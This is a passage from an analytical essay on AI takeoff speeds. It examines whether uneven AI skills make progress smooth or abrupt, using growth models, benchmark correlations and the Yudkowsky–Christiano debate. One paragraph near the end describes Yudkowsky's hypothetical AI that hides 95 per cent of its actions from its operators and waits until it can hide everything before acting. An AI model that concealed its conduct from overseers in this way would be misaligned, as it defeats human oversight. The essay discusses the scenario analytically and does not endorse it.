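The model also takes the list of tasks as fixed, although a redesign may remove a task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) lets firms choose how to bundle the steps of production into tasks and jobs. A firm can hand AI a run of neighbouring steps, called a chain. The paper shows that the usual rule of giving each step to whoever has the comparative advantage in it can then fail. One possible reason is that passing work to a person and back again costs more than letting the AI do a middle step badly. In that case, a weak skill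 might hold back the whole less than it would if the firm assigned each step separately.

AI might also raise the elasticity. Trammell and Korinek note that it may change over time, and discuss work by the economist William Nordhaus on what would follow if AI made machines and labour much better substitutes. If the elasticity between them stayed above one, accumulating machines would be enough to sustain exponential growth, even without further technical progress. Something similar could happen with skills. In the example with ten skills, suppose one has already reached 1,000 and a redesign raises the elasticity from 0.5 to 2. Output rises from 1.11 to 16.5, although no skill has improved.

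Such a redesign may come in large steps. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) combines Kremer's assumption that the qualities of tasks multiply with a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose she splits her day equally between two tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time she gives it. A machine that does one task only 60 per cent as well as she did still raises the value of the product by a fifth, because she doubles the quality of the other.

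Gans and Goldfarb find that automating one task changes the benefit of automating the rest, so a firm may have to automate several at once for the change to be worthwhile. Their result concerns adoption, but it means that firms could suddenly change how they use AI even if its abilities improve smoothly.

The relevant elasticity depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Over a weekend, factories, contracts and the division of work between people and machines would stay much as they were, so the short-run elasticity applies and a weak skill is a severe constraint. Over twenty years, people could reorganise most of what they do. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest against the fastest scenarios. An AI system very good at redesigning processes could weaken the argument by finding a better arrangement within hours, though people or machines would still have to build any new factory it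 required.

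## Whether skills improve separately or together

When skills are complementary, a skill that lags behind limits the gain from improving the others. But if all ten skills in the elasticity formula double at once, output doubles, whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 2. The bottleneck argument therefore depends on its third and fourth premises, that AI systems gain skills at different times and that no single advance supplies all the missing ones.

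### How a shared cause defeats averaging

Kokotajlo's conjecture that bursts of progress in many capabilities might average out works best if the bursts are independent. Suppose the yearly gain in each of *n* skills varies around its usual size with a standard deviation of *s*. The gains in any two skills have a correlation of *c*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The average gain across all the skills then has a standard deviation of:

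*s* × √(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

Adding more skills shrinks the term (1 − *c*)/*n*, which comes from variation specific to each skill, but not the term *c*, which comes from variation that the skills share.

| Correlation between gains | Variation left with 4 skills | Variation left with 100 skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50*s* | 0.10*s* |
| 0.1 | 0.57*s* | 0.33*s* |
| 0.5 | 0.79*s* | 0.71*s* |
| 0.8 | 0.92*s* | 0.90*s* |

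Averaging a hundred unrelated skills removes nine-tenths of the variation. If the skills have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging removes less than a third, and the average of a hundred skills is hardly smoother than the average of four.

AI skills plausibly share causes. A larger training run or a better learning method can improve programming, translation and chemistry at the same time. But a shared cause makes skills improve suddenly only if the cause changes suddenly. If every skill depended on computing power alone, and computing power grew steadily, the skills would improve together but still smoothly. The smoothness would then come entirely from the steady growth in computing power, with no contribution from averaging across skills.

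Past correlations also don't help predict the kind of general discovery that the fourth premise rules out, because skills could improve almost independently right up until somebody made such a discovery.

### Why many steps sharpen a shared gain

When one advance improves every step of a large undertaking, having many steps is a reason to expect sudden progress, although it is usually counted as a reason to expect gradual progress. One simulated cyber-attack on which the UK's AI Security Institute tests models has 32 steps. If one failure ruins a job of that length, much as in Kremer's O-ring model, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent failures, finishes the job 0.95³² = 19.4 per cent of the time. Raising its reliability to 99 per cent at a single step increases that to only 20.2 per cent, while doing so at every step increases it to 72.5 per cent.

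Steady progress can look abrupt for the same reason. In this table the failure rate at every step halves from one row to the next:

| Failure rate per step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 19.4% |
| 2.5% | 44.5% |
| 1.25% | 66.9% |

Someone who tried the system only on the whole job would see almost no successes in the first two rows and then a rapid rise. The speed of that rise depends on how long each halving of the failure rate takes. If it takes a year, the rise from 3 to 67 per cent takes three years. Adding steps does not make the rise much steeper, because each halving of a small failure rate raises the success rate to roughly its square root, however long the job is. A job ten times as long shows nearly the same rise, a little over three halvings later. A sudden jump would require a single advance that cut failures several-fold at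 every step.

The calculation assumes that the system has some chance of completing every step. If one of the 32 steps needs a skill the system lacks entirely, its chance of finishing is zero, however reliable it is at the other 31. The calculation also assumes that the system can't notice a mistake and try again, though real agents often can.

### Many pieces of content, or one general core

Whether one advance could improve everything at once depends on what ability consists of, which is an old dispute. Hanson thinks it is mostly content, meaning many separate facts, methods and tricks that a system has to acquire piece by piece. So in the 2008 debate he was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about Cyc, a project to build machine intelligence from a vast database of logically connected facts. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was not a promising approach, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review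 of their predictions, lists this among the claims that are relatively easy to judge. Language models, which learn from ordinary text by one general method, have since gone much further than Cyc.

Hanson's side can still reasonably reply that a general method of learning is not the same as general ability. A language model can answer medical questions because its training text contains a great deal of medicine, and a model trained without that text would answer them poorly. On this view, the method has become general, but models still acquire content field by field, as fast as people can supply the data.

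But content need not arrive one piece at a time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Hanson expected AIs to start out as uploaded human brains. A working upload would have all of a person's mental skills, so even someone who shares Hanson's view of ability has to ask whether anyone can copy the content all at once.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees to argue directly against the fourth premise. At the start of his recorded discussion of takeoff speeds with Christiano, he explained why he thought the change in design must have been small. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them, yet humans gained access to a great many fields at once. He estimated that chimps have 95 per cent or more of human "brain tech" but far less than 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. He concluded that a precursor with 19 of the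 20 necessary insights need not have anything close to 95 per cent of the ability.

Christiano replies that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not selecting for usefulness. His reply rests on a more general claim, which Yudkowsky quotes, that evolution steadily changes the traits it selects for and can change other traits very quickly. Christiano thinks this explains the human leap more simply than the idea that intelligence is unlike every other technology.

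Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance. He says it gives a reason why AI might follow a different curve from evolution without describing that curve, then relies on the assumption that smoothness is normal. He concedes that systems trained on huge bodies of text have a broad, shallow kind of generality that no animal had, and that their development follows Christiano's path somewhat more closely than human evolution did.

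Suppose a breeder selected monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards technology. Christiano's reply implies that the monkeys would improve gradually and be of some use along the way. If Yudkowsky is right, they might be of almost no use until late in the process. A simple mechanism would favour Yudkowsky's view. If each learner copies a technique correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes on average at the tenth copying. At 95 per cent, it comes at the twentieth. A small gain in the ability to imitate therefore doubles how long every kind of knowledge survives.

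Christiano's reply also depends on developers finding useful improvements soon after they become possible, which aiming at usefulness does not guarantee. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of them in 1969. An improvement that everyone overlooks for long enough can have a large effect when somebody tries it.

Human history contains evidence for both sides. A small change in design gave humans the capacity to learn almost anything, so the fourth premise is not obvious. But people with essentially modern brains took tens of thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge that led to nuclear physics. How strongly this supports gradualism depends on whether an AI with the same capacity would have to accumulate that knowledge again or could read it.

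### What correlated test scores reveal

AI systems now provide evidence that neither side had in 2008. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes two possible worlds that resemble the two sides of the dispute. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. The fourth premise is much more likely to hold in a contingent world.

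AI models' scores on different tests move together. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of AI models that had scores on all twelve main benchmarks of a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The models ranked in a similar order on every pair of benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single weighted sum of each model's scores captured 79 per cent of the variation among the models. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

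Two other collections give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor accounts for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models across six kinds of creative work. In Epoch AI's more varied data, the share is about half. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

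Much of this agreement arises because a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything. Tests that span many years therefore correlate more highly, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The share of variation captured by one component fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and the adjusted scores still had an average correlation of 0.71. A similar correction by Zhu lowered the main factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no drop.

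Model size is another shared cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) expected the main component of benchmark scores to be largely a proxy for size. Zhu, who used Kearns's paper as a template, reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

If yearly gains had a correlation of 0.48, averaging over a hundred skills would remove only about 30 per cent of the variation. But these studies compare how good different models are, including large and small ones released in the same month, while the averaging formula needs the correlation between gains over time. A large model beats a small one at almost everything, even when no skill has suddenly improved. High correlations across models are therefore a reason not to assume that skills improve independently, but only a rough guide to *c*.

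They also do not distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI's best clue is a second, weaker pattern in the data. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks (where the AI takes many actions by itself) and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Nearly all of the highest scorers were versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not automatically become exceptional at mathematics as well. The pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world.

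Two further results weakly support the same conclusion. Krakauer found that one component captured 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after the arrival of models trained to reason at length. The later group contained only four models. Zhu predicted scores on each work-like benchmark from the other eleven. A single general index explained 77 per cent of the variation and three factors explained 81 per cent, but the single index did better when the prediction methods were based on decision trees.

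Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be to find a benchmark of something unusual and see whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But it is hard to know what is unusual for a model when its developer has not disclosed the training data.

### Uneven profiles and their causes

A system could be better at some skills than others even if scores on those skills were perfectly correlated across models. Correlations describe how models differ, so they don't reveal a skill that every model lacks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), the source of the ten GPT-5 scores that Fourati combined, tests for such gaps by measuring broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory and averaged about 64 per cent on the other nine abilities. A factor analysis of models that all scored zero for memory would miss this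 weakness, which matters most to the bottleneck argument.

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single number for this unevenness. The index is the standard deviation, across tasks, of a system's distance from the human average. Each distance is measured in human standard deviations and capped at 3 in either direction. A system that is above the human average by the same amount on every task, or below it by the same amount on every task, scores zero. In the paper's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.99 standard deviations above the average of expert contestants in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, is above those averages by 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an index of 0.91.

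Morris and colleagues offer this apparent smoothing only as an illustration with two tasks, and part of the fall was unavoidable because the mathematics score had little room to rise while the puzzle score had a lot. The mathematics competition has 15 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro already averaged 13.2, and a perfect score would have been only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The cap of 3 causes the same problem more generally, because a system far beyond people at every task would look perfectly smooth even if its lead were ten times larger in some tasks than in others.

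The argument that AI skills will stay uneven is stronger when it explains why they would. The policy researcher Helen Toner gives several reasons in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, but they have no such signal for business strategy or for arranging three children's summer camps. Some work also depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. Toner describes a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university portals with partly outdated guidance, and who relies on knowing whom to call for an exception. In military work, an opponent actively tries to make the system fail, a problem that scientists using AI in their own laboratory do not face. Much work that seems mental, such as advising on a home-built experiment, also draws on years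 of handling equipment.

These causes bear on the fourth premise as well as the third. Many lagging skills lag for the same reason, so one advance could improve several of them at once. A method of training models on tasks with no checkable answer might improve both strategy and event planning, but it would do much less for a robot's grip or a model's resistance to trickery. The best evidence for the fourth premise is therefore that the causes differ, and a long list of weak skills is poor evidence for it if most of them share one cause.

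Toner expects AI to improve in many of the areas where it is now weak, and she wants forecasters to pay more attention to the order in which that happens. She does not claim that the gaps are permanent or that they will prevent upheaval. She also accepts that those who disagree with her may be right, including people who expect AI to automate its own research and then fix its remaining weaknesses.

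### A leap on one test and a steady index

In 2026 scores on one benchmark rose sharply while the broadest measure of capability stayed close to its trend. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. By July the best score was 30 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard test software, according to the foundation's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation treats that score as the like-for-like figure.

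The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, rose much less dramatically. Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points in about thirteen months. At the trend since September 2024, about 14 points a year, the gain would have been 15. The extra 2 points equal less than two months of progress at that rate. Nobody can measure the leap on ARC-AGI-3 this way, because the test had no earlier trend.

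One explanation, which people would expect from the bottleneck argument, is that a particular skill improved enormously while overall capability improved a little. Another is that no separate skill jumped. Epoch AI fits each benchmark with an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of general capability, and where the curve is steep, a little extra capability raises the score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 may have a steep curve that the best models climbed in 2026. If the second explanation is right, a smooth rise in general capability can take AI from failure to success on a new kind of task within six months.

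The steadiness of the index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because combining tests itself smooths the trend. In a plain average of 39 benchmarks, a 62-point rise on one adds only 1.6 points if the others stay the same. Epoch AI's index uses a more elaborate method, but it also extracts what its benchmarks have in common, so it mostly leaves out a leap confined to one of them. The index would still show a jump in many tested skills at once, and through September 2026 it showed no sizable one. It cannot show a jump in skills that nobody has written a test for, and several of the weaknesses on Toner's list are hard to test.

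## What changes when people cover the missing skills

An AI system with one poor skill can still be useful if a person supplies that skill. A hospital can use a program that reads scans well but writes letters badly, because a doctor can write the letters. Whether such arrangements make a takeoff smoother depends on how people and machines divide the work, and on what happens when people no longer do any of it.

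### The leap on the day of replacement

The uneven-skills argument for a jump is about machines that replace a person outright. In its example, bicycle safety improves suddenly on the day self-driving cars take over.

AI Impacts mainly replies that people usually work alongside machines first. It admits that these combinations are less efficient than a fully integrated system, but they deliver much of the benefit earlier. It also points out that large discontinuities are rare, even though one kind of process often replaces another and the same argument would predict a leap each time.

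It makes an exception for speed, because a computer cannot make a human driver react faster. Automatic emergency braking is a partial counterexample, since the computer takes over when reaction time matters most. But the exception still covers a lot of work, because speed is one of AI's main advantages. An AI that drafts a contract in a minute saves a lawyer the time of drafting it, but she still has to spend an afternoon reading it.

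### Filling the gaps

The AI researcher Richard Ngo expects few thresholds in AI's impact because, at any point, people will do whatever AI systems cannot. If a piece of research consists of 100 tasks, AI might do 5 of them at first and 15 later, with people doing the rest. The work would speed up without a sudden handover from people to machines.

Amdahl's law complicates the end of this story. Suppose the tasks follow one another, each takes a person the same time, and AI does any task it can do a thousand times faster:

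| Tasks AI does | Speed of the whole, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 9.9 |
| 99 | 91 |
| 100 | 1,000 |

The early rows fit Ngo's picture well. But handing over the hundredth task makes the project eleven times faster, because by then that task, done by a person, takes nine-tenths of the total time.

Christiano's answer to this possibility, in *Takeoff speeds*, is that people will be improving a process's output only modestly by the time they leave it. The last row of the table assumes that AI goes from useless at the final task to a thousand times faster than a person in one step. If AI instead improves gradually, the person stays until the machine is slightly better than she is. Replacing her with a machine 10 per cent faster would raise the speed of the whole process from 91 to 99. The rest of the gain comes as the machine improves,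 which takes about ten years if its speed at the task doubles every year, or ten months if it doubles every month. This answer does not apply to a skill that AI lacks entirely until late and then gains all at once.

In the commentary that opens his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how machines replaced people at Go.

He is right that each individual horse was replaced abruptly. It supplied all the pulling power until its owner bought a lorry, and nobody ran vehicles in which a horse added the last few per cent. But owners had different routes and loads, so they had reason to switch at different times. Horses and motor vehicles shared the roads for decades, and transport as a whole changed gradually.

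Go is a better example for Yudkowsky. He points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added only a little to earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in how well machines played. People had not been making up for the weaknesses of earlier programs, because a champion gains little from a much weaker partner. But the best play by any human or machine improved much less than the best play by machines. AlphaGo won four games out of five, which the usual rating formula predicts for a player rated about 240 points above the opponent, though five games are a small sample. Go is also close to being a single skill. The example shows that people cannot smooth progress in a task they cannot usefully share with a machine, but it does not settle what happens in work with many parts.

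Yudkowsky has a stronger point about work in which people set the pace. He notes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. He expects this to remain true until an AI can bypass the bureaucracy. If he is right, the gains from AI will have little visible effect for years while people remain in the process, and then many will take effect together. But to bypass the bureaucracy, an AI would also have to test the vaccine, make it and get it to patients, or persuade people to do so without the usual approvals. His scenario therefore requires AI to gain several missing skills at about the same time.

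### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Jones and Tonetti reach a result close to Christiano's by a different route. In their model, a firm can do any task with workers or with machines, and it chooses whichever is cheaper. Let a machine cost *r* an hour and complete *ψ*ₖ units of the task in that time, while a worker costs *w* an hour and completes *ψ*ₗ. The firm switches to machines when the cost per unit is the same:

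*r*/*ψ*ₖ = *w*/*ψ*ₗ

They then split the growth of productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it) into several parts. One part comes from the act of automating. For a task that is just changing hands, it is proportional to:

(*wL* − *rK*) / *PY*

Here *wL* is the cost of doing the task with workers, *rK* is the cost of doing it with machines, and *PY* is the value of everything the firm produces. The two costs are equal at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come afterwards, as the machine keeps improving.

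Suppose a clerk checks invoices at a cost of £3 each. A machine can do the same job for £6, and its cost falls by 20 per cent a year. The firm switches after a little over three years, when the machine's cost reaches £3, so it saves nothing at first. Five years later it pays about £1 an invoice. A graph of the firm's cost per invoice bends downward at the switch but doesn't jump. The bend can still be sharp. If the machine's cost halved every month, the firm would be paying less than a penny an invoice nine months after switching.

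The result assumes that firms can choose the cheaper method and take wages and prices as given. It also assumes that machines and workers are perfect substitutes within the task, with any difference between them counted in how much each produces. Most importantly, productivity, wages and the cost of machines must change smoothly, so that no firm skips past the point where the two methods cost the same. Jones and Tonetti note that productivity jumps at first when automation is not smooth. The model also leaves out the cost of reorganising, although firms may have to automate several connected tasks at once for the change to be profitable.

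### When the handover comes late

A sudden fall in the cost of machines breaks the smoothness condition. If a clerk checks invoices for £3 each and the machine's cost drops overnight from £6 to 30p, the firm switches at once and saves £2.70 per invoice. The machine has become twenty times cheaper, but the firm's cost falls only tenfold, because the firm was paying the clerk £3 rather than paying £6 for the machine. Having people who can already do the work therefore reduces the effect of a jump, though by less the closer the machine was to human level beforehand.

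The effect on the whole firm depends on how much of its work AI takes over. If invoices account for 2 per cent of the firm's costs, a 90 per cent saving on them cuts total costs by 1.8 per cent. If a single advance brought the same saving to work that makes up half the firm's costs, the total would fall by 45 per cent, and the firm would produce about 80 per cent more for each pound it spent.

AI Impacts gives a reason to expect few windfalls of this kind. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed would jump but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as theory and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument also depends on manufacturers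 being able to foresee the threshold.

A law can produce a jump even if the technology improves steadily. Suppose a law requires a person to check every invoice, at £3 each, while the cost of machine checking gradually falls to 30p. When the government repeals the law, firms immediately save £2.70 an invoice.

Self-driving cars are a case of this kind, which explains why the uneven-skills argument seems so convincing for them. Suppose that, over some distance, human drivers have 10 collisions with bicycles and 10 on icy roads, while self-driving cars have 1 and 19. If every collision counts equally, the two are equally safe. Switching to self-driving cars at that point would cut bicycle collisions by 90% and nearly double those on ice, leaving the total unchanged. If regulators instead wait until the cars also match people on ice, the total falls from 20 to 11 when they allow the switch.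 Individual abilities can jump whenever a machine replaces a person, but overall performance jumps only if the replacement comes after the machine has already matched the person overall.

AI Impacts describes a related argument that human level is a threshold, because where people do most of the work, a machine slightly worse than them might be worth little and a slightly better one might be worth a great deal. It replies that people vary in skill and that the gap between people and machines varies by task, so machines overtake people at many different points. It would reconsider if people turned out to differ very little in some ability that matters everywhere.

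The strength of this reply depends on the speed of progress. Suppose clerks in different firms cost between £1.50 and £6 an invoice. If a machine's cost falls by 20 per cent a year, it takes about six years to go from matching the most expensive clerks to matching the cheapest. If its cost halves every month, it takes two months.

### Twelve medical reviews in two days

Medical research offers a real example of people covering the missing skills. A systematic review answers a question, such as whether a drug works, by finding and combining all the relevant studies under strict rules. A medical review typically takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, and reviewers spend much of that time reading the titles and abstracts of thousands of papers.

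*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) describes a system called otto-SR that reproduced and updated 12 reviews in two days. The reviews were a whole issue from Cochrane, one of the leading organisations in the field, and would have taken about 12 work-years by conventional methods. In tests on other reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant papers when screening, compared with 81.7 per cent for people working in pairs, and was about as good as they were at rejecting irrelevant ones. It also extracted data from papers with 93.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.7 per cent for people.

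People did more of the work than a reader would infer from the headline figure. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao says the aim was to automate the two most labour-intensive tasks, screening and data extraction. A later version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* adds a third task, judging each study's risk of bias, and leaves out the figures of two days and 12 work-years. It also specifies that two people reviewed every discrepancy. Across the 12 reviews, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, whereas the original reviewers had found 64. The new data made two results statistically significant and a third no longer significant, but people had verified the data used in those calculations.

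In *The Shape of AI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that people also had to step in because the system could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, which human reviewers do routinely. He attributes less than 1 per cent of the errors to these gaps, a figure that does not appear in the study's abstracts. He concludes that twelve work-years become two days only if an expert handles the exceptions.

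A small share of the errors can account for a large share of the time. Suppose the remaining human work took 1 per cent of the original labour. Twelve work-years are about 2,760 working days, so the remainder would take one person nearly 28 days. With the system's two days, the total would be about 30 days, and the speed-up would fall from roughly 1,400 times to 93.

Reviewers have been combining people and software in this way for years. Bond University's *2 week systematic reviews (2weekSR)* describes how four experienced reviewers, using their institute's automation tools, finished a full review in nine working days in January 2019. In one comparison from that period, reported in *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature*, the manual review took 126 hours. Software cut the stages it covered from about 42 hours to 12, saving 24 per cent of the total. Even software that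 finished those stages instantly would have saved only 33 per cent.

This history supports AI Impacts' reply to the uneven-skills argument. Machines became very good at screening papers before they could complete a review alone, and reviewers could use that skill straight away. A review is easier to divide between people and machines than a car journey, because one stage can finish before its results are used in the next.

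Newer systems are designed to remove people from the process. *AgentSLR* describes one that covers everything from finding articles to writing the report. On reviews of nine dangerous pathogens, it performed comparably to human researchers and cut the time from about seven weeks to 20 hours. But experienced reviewers who spoke to The New Republic thought reliable, fully automated reviews were far off. They pointed out that AI tools can give different answers to the same question and cannot search every database.

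In November 2025 Cochrane and three other major review organisations said in a joint statement that reviewers remain responsible for whatever an AI tool produces and must test it rigorously before relying on it. As long as people are catching the tools' mistakes, the extra work these rules require is small compared with the errors they prevent. If the tools become better than the people checking them and the rules stay in place, the amount of work reviewers could be saving will grow, and they will gain all of that saving at once when the organisations relax the rules.

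## What happens when the last missing skill arrives

When skills are complementary, early breakthroughs raise output only a little and late ones raise it a lot. Suppose ten skills with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 all start at level 1 and rise to 1,000 one after another. Output is about 1.1 after the first breakthrough, 2 after the fifth and 9.9 after the ninth. The tenth raises it about a hundredfold, to 1,000.

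Suppose one breakthrough comes each year. The tenth year's gain would have taken about 18 years at the average pace of the first nine years, and nearly seven even at the pace of the ninth year, when output doubled. Measured against the nine-year average, this is a discontinuity of a size that AI Impacts considers rare, and it comes from the same formula that made the first breakthrough seem to have little effect.

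Whatever the elasticity, the ten breakthroughs take output from 1 to 1,000. If the early steps are small, the later ones have to be large:

| Elasticity | First step multiplies output by | Last step multiplies output by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict minimum) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 373 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 101 |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 1.2 |

Greater complementarity strengthens the bottleneck argument against an early jump but weakens it against a late one. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, growth explodes only after machines take over the last weak links.

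### The spacing of the remaining weaknesses

Under the strict rule, where the weakest skill alone sets output, fixing that skill multiplies output by at most the ratio of the second weakest to the weakest. A system with skills at 1, 50, 60 and 80 improves 50-fold when its developers raise the first to 50 or more. Fixing the skills at 50 and 60, in turn, then adds 20 and 33 per cent. The first jump is smaller if skills can partly replace one another. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, fixing the first skill multiplies this system's output by at most 21.

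Progress is smooth only if the weakest skill is always followed closely by the next weakest. A thousandfold rise in output takes at least 18 steps if no step exceeds 50 per cent. Having many weak skills does not guarantee such small steps. In the example with ten skills, nine are still weak after the first breakthrough, but all nine are at 1, and no skill is between 1 and 1,000.

The example also assumes that the last skill makes its full improvement in one step. If it improves only tenfold, output rises from 9.9 to about 92, which is nearly tenfold too. When only one weak skill is left, the other skills no longer dampen the effect of improving it, so the system improves as smoothly or as suddenly as that skill does.

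### One late insight

In *The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an extreme case in which human-level AI is delayed because programmers cannot find one key insight. When somebody finds it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without passing through the levels in between. Observers might have no warning, because AI research may lack milestones that show how much work remains.

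The speed of a takeoff also depends on which piece arrives last. Bostrom considers copying a human brain in software, which needs powerful computers, brain scanners and programs that turn the scans into a working model. If the scanners or the programs come last, computing power may already be plentiful, and nobody will have tried very hard to make the copies run efficiently. The first copies could then improve quickly. If computing power comes last, researchers could presumably begin with slow or partial copies, and progress would be more gradual.

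His most concrete example is an AI that already has a computer's speed and memory, and whose missing skill is reading. Once it learns to read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, it masters everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks and knows far more than any person.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, doubted that developers would build such a system, since they would surely have let it read most of the internet while it was still learning to read. Another commenter suggested that machines below some level might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this only moves the jump elsewhere and leaves it unexplained. Language models have since developed much as the first commenter expected. Companies trained them on a large part of the web while they still reasoned poorly, so the models had gained much of the benefit of reading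 it before they came near human level. That counts against Bostrom's example, though it leaves open whether some other insight is missing.

Yudkowsky's point about 19 insights out of 20 applies whichever skill is missing, and the elasticity formula makes it precise. If a system has 19 skills at 1,000 and one at 1, its output at an elasticity of 0.5 is 19.6, about 2 per cent of what it would be with all twenty at 1,000. It would reach 95 per cent only if the skills were perfect substitutes, which the bottleneck argument denies.

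Gradualists who use the bottleneck argument can't easily also rely on Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI will have almost as large an effect. A system that is 5 per cent worse than the most powerful AI at every skill produces 95 per cent as much, but one that matches it in all but a single skill may produce almost nothing by comparison. The two claims are compatible only if the AI that comes just before the most powerful one is a little worse at every skill.

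In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky asks which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. He also asks which cryptocurrency had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

Amazon and Bitcoin are weak examples of an ability that needs all its parts. In both markets the leader attracts most of the customers, so a rival can be nearly as good and still earn very little. One company's value can also jump while retail trade as a whole grows smoothly. The Flyer is a better example, but aeroplanes carried few passengers for years afterwards. This fits AI Impacts' view that new technologies start high mainly on measures that matter little. Its example is the first aeroplane's width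 of 40 feet.

Some abilities may be useful only when they are complete. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they could still catch it. If it became certain that it could hide everything, it could act, so gaining the last 5 per cent of this ability would change its behaviour far more than gaining the first 95 per cent.

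Small missing pieces have held back AI before. *"Obvious" Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of gradient descent, a method that improves a neural network by repeatedly making small changes to its numbers. In the twentieth century, nobody knew how to make it work on networks with several layers of intermediate numbers. Programmers had to learn many tricks, such as choosing the starting numbers so that they did not grow too large. Each trick was minor compared with the method that depended on it, as Yudkowsky would expect. But programmers needed several, so the example does not show that any single trick produced a jump.

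### Reverse salients

Smaller jumps of this kind already happen in ordinary products. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* (December 2025) borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for the single technical or social problem that often stalled the development of electrical systems. Mollick thinks such problems can make people believe that AI will never manage a task, even though it lacks only one skill.

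Mollick writes that when a bottleneck breaks, "everything behind it comes flooding through." His main example is making slides. For over a year, language models had been able to summarise a book or report, but to turn the summary into a presentation they had to write code that built each slide, and the results were rather dull. Google then released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could produce coherent text, and combined it with its Gemini model in NotebookLM, an application that could now draw each slide as a single picture, in styles from hand-drawn to 1980s punk.

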